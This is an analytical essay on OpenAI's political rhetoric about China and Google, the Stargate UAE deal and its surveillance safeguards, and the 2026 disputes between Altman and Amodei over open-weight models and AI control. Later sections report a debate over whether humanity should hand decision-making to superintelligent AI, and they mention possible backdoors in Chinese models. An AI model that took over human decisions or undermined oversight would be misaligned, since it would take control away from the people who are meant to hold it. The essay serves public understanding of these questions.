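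The known government use of OpenAI's models is much tamer. In a pilot covering food imports, Abu Dhabi has translated a set of its regulations into a form that AI can read, so that the models can help officials check permit applications. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report from the state news agency, says officials can trace each assessment to a rule and remain accountable for the decision. This could well help food importers. But the same method would work just as well on applications to hold public meetings, and outsiders would have no obvious way to find out if the government had extended it to those applications.

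Lehane's letter also suggested a stricter condition than the principle. To protect American technology in Tier I data centres, he wrote, the rules could forbid using the centres for military or intelligence missions on behalf of "human rights violators". Reuters reported that Emirati officials have discussed putting parts of the wider campus project that would hold military data inside mountains. Nobody has said that OpenAI's models would run there. If they did, OpenAI would have to argue that the UAE isn't a human rights violator or that its own suggested condition doesn't apply.

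### Washington's friends and democratic governments

Critics have concluded that "democratic" here means aligned with the United States. Sherwood News pointed out that OpenAI talked about democratic rails while Gulf monarchies with histories of human rights violations were adopting American AI. The Preamble notes that the US State Department itself classifies the UAE as authoritarian. Langlois, writing about Trump's Gulf trip, called the Gulf states "modern police states" and the UAE the most glaring example.

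To qualify, the UAE had to protect the chips, give up Chinese AI partners and invest in American data centres. None of these conditions concerns how it treats its citizens, which is the best evidence for the critics. If the Emirates had held free elections but kept buying from Huawei, it would presumably have lost the deal. Nor do the programme's three aims depend on a country's form of government. OpenAI's security statement lists them as maintaining its technological lead, building a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America.

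OpenAI can partly defend the idea of democratic AI in Abu Dhabi by arguing that "democratic" describes the AI and not the country. Its May 2025 definition covers how people develop and use AI, and a monarchy can allow a tool that serves its users honestly, just as it can allow shops to sell a foreign newspaper. But the third principle restricts what governments do, so a model that answers every question fairly still wouldn't qualify if the police used it to find critics. In its 2026 statement on national security work, OpenAI wrote that AI should "strengthen democratic institutions rather than concentrate power". In a country without strong elected national institutions, AI that makes the government more capable mostly strengthens the ruling families.

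The programme includes democracies as well as autocracies. OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students, and in February 2026 it launched OpenAI for India with the Tata Group, describing India as "the world's largest democracy" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI evidently likes to mention when a customer is a democracy, but it doesn't require customers to be democratic.

### The case for working with the UAE

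OpenAI argues that the UAE was going to build AI anyway, and that the world is better off if it uses American systems. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* reports that the company presents the deal as a way to pre-empt Chinese influence. The UAE has money, energy and a long-standing plan to become an AI power. If American companies refused to sell to it, it could get chips from Huawei and models from Chinese labs, and neither would ask the government to respect privacy.

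The argument is especially strong for models. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI keeps its models on machines it helps operate, so it can refuse to deploy a dangerous version and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Ordinary Emiratis also get a capable assistant from a company that has promised to tell them when their government restricts the assistant. A boycott would deny them that assistant and leave the government free to use models without those limits. American pressure has already changed G42's behaviour, and MEA Tech Watch says the UAE removed Huawei from its networks to secure Microsoft's investment.

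This is a good argument against refusing all business with the UAE, but a weaker one for this deal, because G42 sold its Chinese holdings more than a year before Stargate UAE. Washington got that concession because it controlled the supply of chips, and it could have asked for a concession on surveillance as well. The deal also doesn't stop the Emirati government from using American AI for permits and Chinese AI for policing. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told MEA Tech Watch's source that Chinese systems already used in Emirati surveillance would remain for years.

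The American terms that are said to control how the UAE uses the technology come from two sources. The safeguards that the Commerce Department announced control who gets chips and computing power, while the limits on surveillance come from OpenAI. In its February 2026 rules, which explicitly cover OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable "persecution or mass surveillance". In a letter to Amnesty International that May, OpenAI (2026) repeated that it prohibits mass domestic surveillance by users of its services.

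These commitments are meaningful and stricter than anything known to bind a government that runs a downloaded Chinese model. The word "mass" leaves a gap, since a state can silence a journalist by watching only her, but the rule against persecution should cover that case. Enforcement is the bigger weakness. OpenAI told Amnesty that its contract with the US Department of War bans mass domestic surveillance and that its own embedded staff would provide oversight. In the letter, OpenAI describes no comparable contract with the UAE. It refers to working with "democratic governments" within clear frameworks, but it is unclear what framework applies to other governments.

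OpenAI would also have to enforce the rules against an investor. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. A year later, as Altman signed the new agreements in Abu Dhabi, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company can police a customer who also finances it, but it has a financial reason not to look too closely. An outside auditor with access to usage records would make the promise much easier to believe.

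### The campus after the Iran war

Aschenbrenner had worried that someone would steal model weights from a cluster in the Emirates, but the first physical threat came from missiles. After the Iran war began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

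Reuters' sources said that by September the UAE was planning to spread most of the five gigawatts across the country instead of building it all on one campus. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and interceptors for drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". Both statements may be accurate about the $30 billion first phase, which the sources also expected to continue, with some extra protection.

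In December 2026, G42's data centre company finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus*. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before putting it into service, and G42 was preparing for the next phase. OpenAI had promised that the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026. They make up a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus that the two presidents unveiled.

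## Altman's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over who should control AI

In his 2024 op-ed, Altman described only two possible futures, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by authoritarian governments. By the summer of 2026, his most visible opponent was Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American company. They disagreed about who should be able to use powerful AI and what rules should apply to it, and the dispute sharpened after the release of a Chinese model.

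In mid-July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled the best models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 didn't refute that estimate, because the British and American government testing institutes reported on 23 July that its cyber abilities were well below those of other frontier models.

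### The proposed ban on Chinese models

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some American officials were again looking for ways to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Anonymous sources said that the year before, the administration had considered putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, using the department's powers over supply chains, and having security agencies warn companies against the models. The White House had also considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. That would have been close to a ban, since hardly any company could honestly give such a guarantee. Officials who didn't want to hold back innovation had stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

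David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed labs, which he said wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources, who didn't name the labs, said that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made it easier to suspect his company when he called a world that ran on open-weight models a "dystopian hellscape", though he later said he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese AI. American startups urged the White House to leave the models alone. "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die," one founder said, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

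The New York Times later reported that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. After an outcry from the rest of the industry, the administration backed off for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive.

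### The open letter

The outcry included a letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. The signatories argued that open-weight models cut costs, free customers from relying on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. They also warned against "concentrating advanced AI capabilities behind a small number of closed models". OpenAI makes its money largely from closed models.

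Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 signatories, without OpenAI. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list, but Anthropic had not.

OpenAI had seemed to be on the other side a few days earlier. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two labs as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson nevertheless told Axios that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI hadn't explained how the framework would work.

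The letter doesn't mention China. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", so OpenAI could sign and still accept a ban on Kimi K3 if it thought the ban wasn't premature. OpenAI also didn't have to withdraw its complaint about DeepSeek, because the signatories defended distillation as a common and useful technique but allowed for targeted action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

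### What changed after March 2025

In March 2025 Lehane suggested keeping at least some Chinese models out of data centres in allied countries. In July 2026 OpenAI publicly asked the government to evaluate new models and opposed premature limits on open ones. Brockman came closest to rejecting a ban when journalists asked him about it on 23 July. He said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", but, as Forlini (2026) observed in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, he didn't directly say that he opposed a ban.

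OpenAI had moved from suggesting that some customers be denied Chinese models to speaking in favour of access. The two positions are compatible, because Lehane wrote about data centres in allied countries, while the 2026 debate was about what American companies could use. OpenAI doesn't withdraw its earlier suggestion in any of these accounts, and its complaint about distillation also stayed the same. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Brockman told reporters he hadn't been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. The Times' report could still be right, because a colleague could have lobbied instead, and the request could have been for something milder than a ban.

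OpenAI's interests had changed too. It had released its own open-weight models in August 2025. Altman told reporters that month that it did so partly because the world would otherwise be "mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to R&D World. OpenAI also had new reasons to fear government intervention. In June 2026 the Trump administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini suspects that OpenAI didn't want Washington deciding which models companies could offer. If officials got used to banning Moonshot's models, they might find it easier to block OpenAI's.

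### Anthropic's alternative to a ban

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considered the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat. The worst model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry, and restricting what American businesses may download would not prevent that. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argued that a ban wouldn't help much with this either, because such people are unlikely to be running legitimate American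 businesses.

This is a strong argument about those two dangers, but it doesn't address the danger that a Chinese model might contain a back door and harm the American company using it. A source told Axios that officials wanted to publicise that danger.

Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China can't make many advanced chips itself, and larger models need more computing power, so he thought it couldn't overtake the United States without American hardware. He also wanted to deter large-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the frontier with fewer chips. He described these distillation operations as "backed by an authoritarian state". Lehane had similarly claimed that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and Amodei gave no more evidence in his statement than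 Lehane had.

Finally, Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin. If Congress passed such a law and Moonshot declined to submit its next model, American officials would have to either keep the model out, effectively banning it, or let it in and apply the law only to companies that obeyed. Amodei saw part of this problem, writing that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought it might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

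Amodei agreed with much of the open letter but disputed the claim that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories' best example was software, where a defender with a good model can find a flaw and patch it. Amodei's was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. Both examples are reasonable, so whether wide access favors defenders probably depends on the type of attack. This supports his view that developers should test a model before releasing it.

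All three of Amodei's measures would also help Anthropic commercially. Chinese labs with fewer chips and less access to Claude's outputs would be weaker competitors, and mandatory tests are easier for a rich company to pass. That doesn't make his arguments wrong. Altman and the signatories also had commercial interests, and Forlini wasn't convinced by any of them.

### Altman's warning about control in too few hands

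Altman had meanwhile begun to talk more about a danger at home. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he warned that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI. He thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because frightened people want to protect the world and decide that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) thought this almost certainly referred to Amodei, but Altman doesn't name him in any of the quoted remarks.

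That autumn, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He could understand why some people who feared the technology wanted to leave it to a single lab that would distribute the benefits, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*.

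Huxiu published a longer account in Chinese that condenses and rearranges the conversation and includes a question about events after Politico first published. It is therefore more reliable for Altman's positions than for his exact words or when he said them. In it, Altman places the single lab in San Francisco and describes two ways AI could go wrong. People might lose control of it, or they might restrict it so heavily in the name of safety that only a few companies, a few oligarchs or even one superpower could have it.

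The last possibility is hard to reconcile with the 2024 op-ed's claim that there was "no third option." If one American lab or the American government alone controlled AI, no authoritarian state would be in charge, but Altman now thought the result could also be a disaster.

Altman attributed the view that one lab should control AI to a group of people in San Francisco, though he was answering a question about Anthropic, and Huxiu's summary attributes the view to the company. The Next Web describes Anthropic as wanting to keep the frontier among "a handful of accountable labs", which is the outlet's interpretation and still means more than one lab. Amodei asked for no such thing in his July statement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the rules the company proposed would apply only to frontier models.

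This reply answers part of Altman's objection. He supported tests and limits for the most advanced models but opposed requiring licenses for models a generation or two behind them, even if some bad things happened as a result. Amodei wanted to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. They still disagree about how to decide which models are exempt. Altman compares a model with its competitors, while Amodei asked in July for tests of everything "sufficiently capable". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, but Altman's rule might exempt it by then because better models existed. Amodei's rule would still cover it, and would cover more developers as the technology got cheaper.

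The companies had also backed different bills in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. In July OpenAI endorsed one without those provisions. The bill Anthropic endorsed would have given outsiders more power over the labs, including Anthropic.

Altman's remedy was to put the technology in the public's hands. But using a model doesn't give people control over it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a small business gets a useful tool but no say in what OpenAI trains next. Open weights give people more control, because nobody can take away the files once people have downloaded them, but OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its most powerful models.

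Altman also wanted elected governments to have a role. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he told investors that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", according to Gizmodo. In July he talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI development in an emergency, and wanted the government to decide through democratic processes whether to slow it, Axios reported. In September he confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's new Astra model before release. The review was voluntary, he told Axios, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

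Altman and Amodei still agreed on a good deal. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in a September essay, Altman supported him the same day and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff.

### Chips and China's position

They disagreed more clearly about chips. In the March 2025 letter, Lehane had suggested tightening controls on some chips that China could use. That August, Altman told reporters his instinct was that export controls don't work. According to Huxiu, he said in 2026 that Washington was treating chips the way it had treated uranium centrifuges, and he rejected controls meant to let only Americans benefit from AI.

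Altman is correct that model weights can cross borders over a network, but this doesn't show that controls are useless. A developer still needs a great many chips to train a model, and more to run it for millions of users. If the risk is that a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia and sends it home, the remedy might be to watch data centres in Malaysia more closely. Amodei wanted to deny powerful chips to China, which is compatible with selling them to Brazil or Japan, so he wasn't proposing to reserve AI for Americans. Altman's objection applies better to the old caps on countries such as Poland. OpenAI would also gain from looser rules because it sells data centres and models abroad.

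Altman's view of China's position depended on what he was comparing. In February 2026 he called Chinese technology companies' progress "remarkable" and said they were near the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). In the interview that Huxiu reports, he said OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model. Both statements could be true, since the labs' unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell. But Altman presumably can't see Moonshot's or DeepSeek's unreleased models, so the second statement is partly a guess.

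Altman still wanted the United States to have the strongest models, the most computing power and the best rules. But if OpenAI's lead was as large as he believed, the country had more time for safety than the company had implied in its warnings to Washington. Amodei was more worried that the lead would disappear, and by 2026 his version of the argument about authoritarian governments was stricter than Altman's.

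### The November exchange about handing decisions to AI

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus on this. Those employees reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even wrong.

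Mills also collected Amodei's own remarks. In February he had said that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He had argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An old slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but it is weak evidence of the company's plans in 2026.

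Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied at length the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and that society shouldn't trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, saying that a dictator might decide faster but that this wouldn't justify giving up self-government. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story.

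Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works well for those examples, since a passenger in a driverless car can still vote on traffic laws. It works less well for the economy he imagined in 2024, though only as a possibility, in which AI would decide who gets what, because such decisions are a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks in his reply.

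Altman had said earlier in November that he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and at a New York Times conference he called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also wrote that nobody should be okay with a handover. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeated slogans about human control without making different products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

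Amodei had a point, because OpenAI also sells systems that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so its customers hand over much the same decisions as Anthropic's do. Amodei also proposed at least one limit, that people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds the next generation of AI. Altman had made a similar argument in September, when he warned the UN Security Council about systems that "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Their public statements suggest that neither man wanted AI to govern.

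### Comparison with the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Altman's complaint about one lab in San Francisco resembles the one Sutskever and Brockman made to Musk in September 2017. Both concerned the danger that a few people would control AGI and nobody could overrule them, even if those people meant well. Sutskever and Brockman objected to what Musk could do if he chose to, and Altman said he understood why frightened people would want a single lab in charge.

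But in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were responding to an actual proposal, which specified a number of board seats and a period of control for Musk, and they could ask him to change the part they objected to. In 2026 Altman was criticising a view that he attributed to people he didn't name, and Anthropic's published proposals don't contain it. As a remedy, Sutskever and Brockman wanted a company whose structure stopped anyone from becoming a dictator, whereas Altman mostly wanted the public to have access to the products. That is closer to what he wrote to Musk in June 2015, when he wanted to use AGI for "individual empowerment".

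Altman is again warning about a domestic rival, in much the same language OpenAI's founders used about Google, but for a new reason. The founders suspected Hassabis of wanting power, while Altman suspects that people who are sincerely afraid of AI will concentrate power to prevent a catastrophe. In 2015 he said that Google must not build AGI first. He hasn't said this about Anthropic, and he supported Amodei's call to slow down.

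The question from 2017 applies to both companies. If Amodei or Altman decided to use a very powerful model in a way the public opposed, someone outside the company would need the authority to stop him. Mandatory testing would give outsiders a little of that authority before a model's release. Wide access to last year's models would give them almost none, because the company's leader would still have a newer one.

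## How far China replaced Google, and why

On 13 March 2025, Lehane sent the White House a fifteen-page document on how to compete with China that didn't mention Google. About six weeks later, another OpenAI executive testified for the US government in federal court in Washington that Google was holding OpenAI back.

### OpenAI's complaints about Google

The witness was Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search, and he was now deciding what to do about it. *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial* (Montoya, 2025) lists three problems Turley described. Google didn't let other companies' AI assistants work smoothly in its Chrome browser. Its contracts with web publishers stopped competitors from getting better terms than Google had. And it had refused to let ChatGPT use its search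 index to keep answers up to date.

Montoya works for a group that campaigns against monopolies, but an email shown at the trial also recorded the refusal. OpenAI asked in July 2024 and Google declined in August, saying the arrangement would involve too many competitors, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025). Turley said ChatGPT was still years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. He also said OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if the court forced Google to sell it.

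Google's lawyer then produced an internal document from 2024, the year of Altman's op-ed, in which Turley had written that ChatGPT was leading the consumer chatbot market and that he didn't see Google as its biggest competitor. Turley replied that he had written it to inspire employees. That may be true, but at least one senior person at OpenAI was by then telling colleagues that Google had fallen behind.

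That September, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to give competitors some search data, but let it keep Chrome and go on paying Apple about $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine (Evans, 2025). OpenAI went back to the judge on 31 October, arguing that Google's plan for carrying out the order was so ambiguous that it would "undermine the goals" of the order and invite disputes, according to MLex's *OpenAI raises concerns over Google's proposed fix to US search monopoly* (2025).

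OpenAI had meanwhile taken the complaint to policymakers. *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter headed "AI for DC", accused Google on 5 August of using its search monopoly "to choke off competition in AI". It warned that AI's benefits might end up "concentrated in the hands of a few (a movie we've seen before)", which is very close to what Altman and Musk were writing to each other in 2015. OpenAI wanted the court to stop Google from making its own AI the default on phones and browsers. It wanted big platforms to let other companies' AI plug into their apps, and either to share the data gathered through unrelated products or to stop training only their own AI on it.

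The newsletter doesn't mention China, but OpenAI did tie its complaint about Google to the contest between countries. It argued that breaking Google's hold would give the United States a set of competing AI champions, and wrote, "That's how American AI wins this global race." This may be right, since competition often makes an industry stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with Lehane's warning to the White House in March that America would lose if its companies had less data than China's. If Google stopped training on its users' data to avoid sharing it, an American lab would have less data and Chinese labs would have as much as before. OpenAI evidently thought that Google, at least, could take such a loss for the sake of competition.

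On 24 September OpenAI met the staff of Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition commissioner. According to the minutes, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*, OpenAI reported "difficulties" in competing with "entrenched companies" and asked regulators to keep large platforms from locking in customers. The minutes name no company besides OpenAI, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025) identifies the entrenched companies as Google, Microsoft and Apple. If so, OpenAI was complaining partly about Microsoft, its largest corporate shareholder. OpenAI didn't file a formal complaint.

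The nearest equivalent in 2026 is a paper that OpenAI (2026) sent to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority on 6 March. The authority was planning to make Google show Android and Chrome users a screen for choosing a search provider. OpenAI asked for the screen to include chatbots that search the web, and to cover voice and image searches as well as typed ones. It wrote that anything narrower risked "entrenching Google at a critical juncture in the evolution of search". It also wanted Google to have four months to comply instead of six. OpenAI never mentions China, national security or democratic AI in the paper, which has seven pages of argument.

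One of OpenAI's requests fits poorly with its talk of helping small newcomers. The authority had proposed a screen listing about twelve providers, five chosen for popularity and seven at random. OpenAI wanted all of them chosen for popularity, which would help ChatGPT and hurt an unknown startup. OpenAI also asked that publishers be able to keep their search content out of all of Google's AI services. There is a fair reason to treat Google differently, because a publisher can't easily block Google's crawler without disappearing from its search results. But a year earlier, Lehane had told the White House that a British plan to let rights holders opt out of AI training, including OpenAI's, would create a barrier to innovation.

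### The memos on Gemini

OpenAI's private messages from late 2025 are about Google too. The Decoder reports that Altman told staff, in a memo that The Information obtained, that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". The Rundown AI dates the memo to October, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 3, and says Google's advances in pretraining were a particular worry. eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* quotes him assuring staff that OpenAI was "catching up fast". He wanted most of the research team to focus on "really getting to superintelligence" even while other companies shipped good models.

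On 1 December Altman declared a "code red". OpenAI would move people onto improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT still had far more, with 800 million a week, but OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed its subscriptions to keep growing. Altman promised to release a new reasoning model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

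OpenAI's "code red" was less dramatic than it sounds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted everyone to set aside less important work and focus on one thing.

In the published excerpts from the two memos, Altman described the harm as OpenAI losing business. The excerpts don't mention China, although DeepSeek had been competing with OpenAI all year, and they don't contain anything like the founders' fear that Google would control AGI.

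OpenAI's rivalry with Google continued in 2026. In June OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, whom Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back along with some of his colleagues in 2024. Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years", according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*. By August Google was the one trying to catch up. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reports that Google rearranged its top ranks, that Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind, and that there was fresh concern about the lab losing its autonomy to Google. In OpenAI's latest known memo, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding goal before a stock market listing planned for 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned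 IPO*.

### The cases side by side

| Date | Audience | Named rival | Feared harm | Remedy sought | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2015 | Musk, by email | Google | The wrong people build AGI first | A new nonprofit lab | None about Google's intentions |
| 2017 (reported) | US intelligence officials | China | China wins with an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in federal money | "I've heard things" |
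| September 2017 | Musk and Altman, by email | Hassabis and Musk | An "AGI dictatorship" | A company that no one person controls | Musk's conduct in the negotiations; nothing on Hassabis |
| May 2023 | General public | None | Superintelligence without adequate safety | An international inspection authority | Comparison with nuclear energy |
| July 2024 | Washington Post readers | Authoritarian governments, chiefly China's and Russia's | They entrench their power and build cyberweapons | Security, infrastructure, clear export rules, global norms | Putin's remark; China's 2030 target |
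| March 2025 | White House | The CCP and DeepSeek | America loses its lead; users lose privacy | Preemption, fair use, exports, infrastructure, government purchasing | R1; Chinese law; the 2030 target |
| April 2025 | US federal court | Google | ChatGPT lacks search data and distribution | Access to Google's search data | Google's refusal of OpenAI's request |
| August 2025 | Washington newsletter readers | Google | The search monopoly spreads to AI | Open defaults, shared data, compatible apps | The court's monopoly ruling |
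| September 2025 | European Commission | "Entrenched companies" | Platforms lock in customers | Quick action by regulators | OpenAI's own experience |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI staff | Google | Lost business | A better ChatGPT; more work on superintelligence | Gemini's progress |
| March 2026 | UK competition authority | Google | Google dominates AI search as well | Chatbots on choice screens | Surveys of how people search |
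| Autumn 2026 | Politico | An unnamed lab in San Francisco | A few people control AI | Wide access; decisions by elected governments | Views he attributed to unnamed people |

The biggest change in 2024 was that OpenAI began to name a rival in public, and the rival it chose was China. It had named none in public when it launched in 2015, in its Charter, or when it proposed international inspections in 2023. In private messages, OpenAI named Google in 2015 and again in 2025. The founders' emails were private and the op-ed was public, so reading only those two makes China seem to have taken Google's place.

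So OpenAI still treated Google as a competitor, and complained about it to a federal court, to Washington policymakers and to regulators in Brussels and London. Google was missing only from OpenAI's requests to the US government for money, permits or relief from rules. Even there, Lehane referred to domestic competitors without naming them. He said newcomers couldn't match the resources of "established hyperscalers", and urged agencies to buy from frontier labs and "not just their legacy IT providers".

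OpenAI did drop its founders' argument that Google shouldn't be first to AGI because nobody could check whoever controlled AGI. In 2025 it argued instead that Google was an unfair competitor. A judge can fix unfair competition by ordering Google to share its search data, but that order wouldn't make Google answerable to anyone if it built AGI.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for OpenAI's turn to China, and they predict different things.

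- *The Chinese threat grew.* OpenAI's warnings should then follow Chinese progress, with few before it and louder ones after each advance.
- *The audience became Washington.* China should then appear when OpenAI addresses American officials and seldom otherwise, whatever the year.
- *The company needed policy favours and infrastructure.* Warnings about China should then come attached to requests, and particularly to requests that a foreign threat helps to justify.
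- *OpenAI became the leader and could no longer campaign against one.* Attacks on Google should then fade after ChatGPT's success in late 2022 and return if Google gets ahead.

The dates don't fit well with the explanation that OpenAI was responding to a growing Chinese threat. Altman published the op-ed in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1. According to The New Yorker's sources, as reported in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), he had been telling intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI programme since 2017, and the agencies found no evidence of one. R1 can't have caused these earlier warnings, but it could explain why the warnings got sharper in March 2025, when Lehane cited DeepSeek even in his argument about copyright. Chinese labs had also been improving steadily before R1, so Altman could point to real progress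 when he wrote the op-ed.

Events in 2026 are harder to reconcile with this explanation. OpenAI's warnings should have been strongest after Kimi K3 came out that July. Instead the company spoke in favor of open models, and by the autumn Altman was arguing against strict chip controls. In March 2025 Lehane had been alarmed by R1 even though he rated it no better than several American models, so Altman's lack of alarm is hard to explain just by a belief that OpenAI's unreleased models were far ahead.

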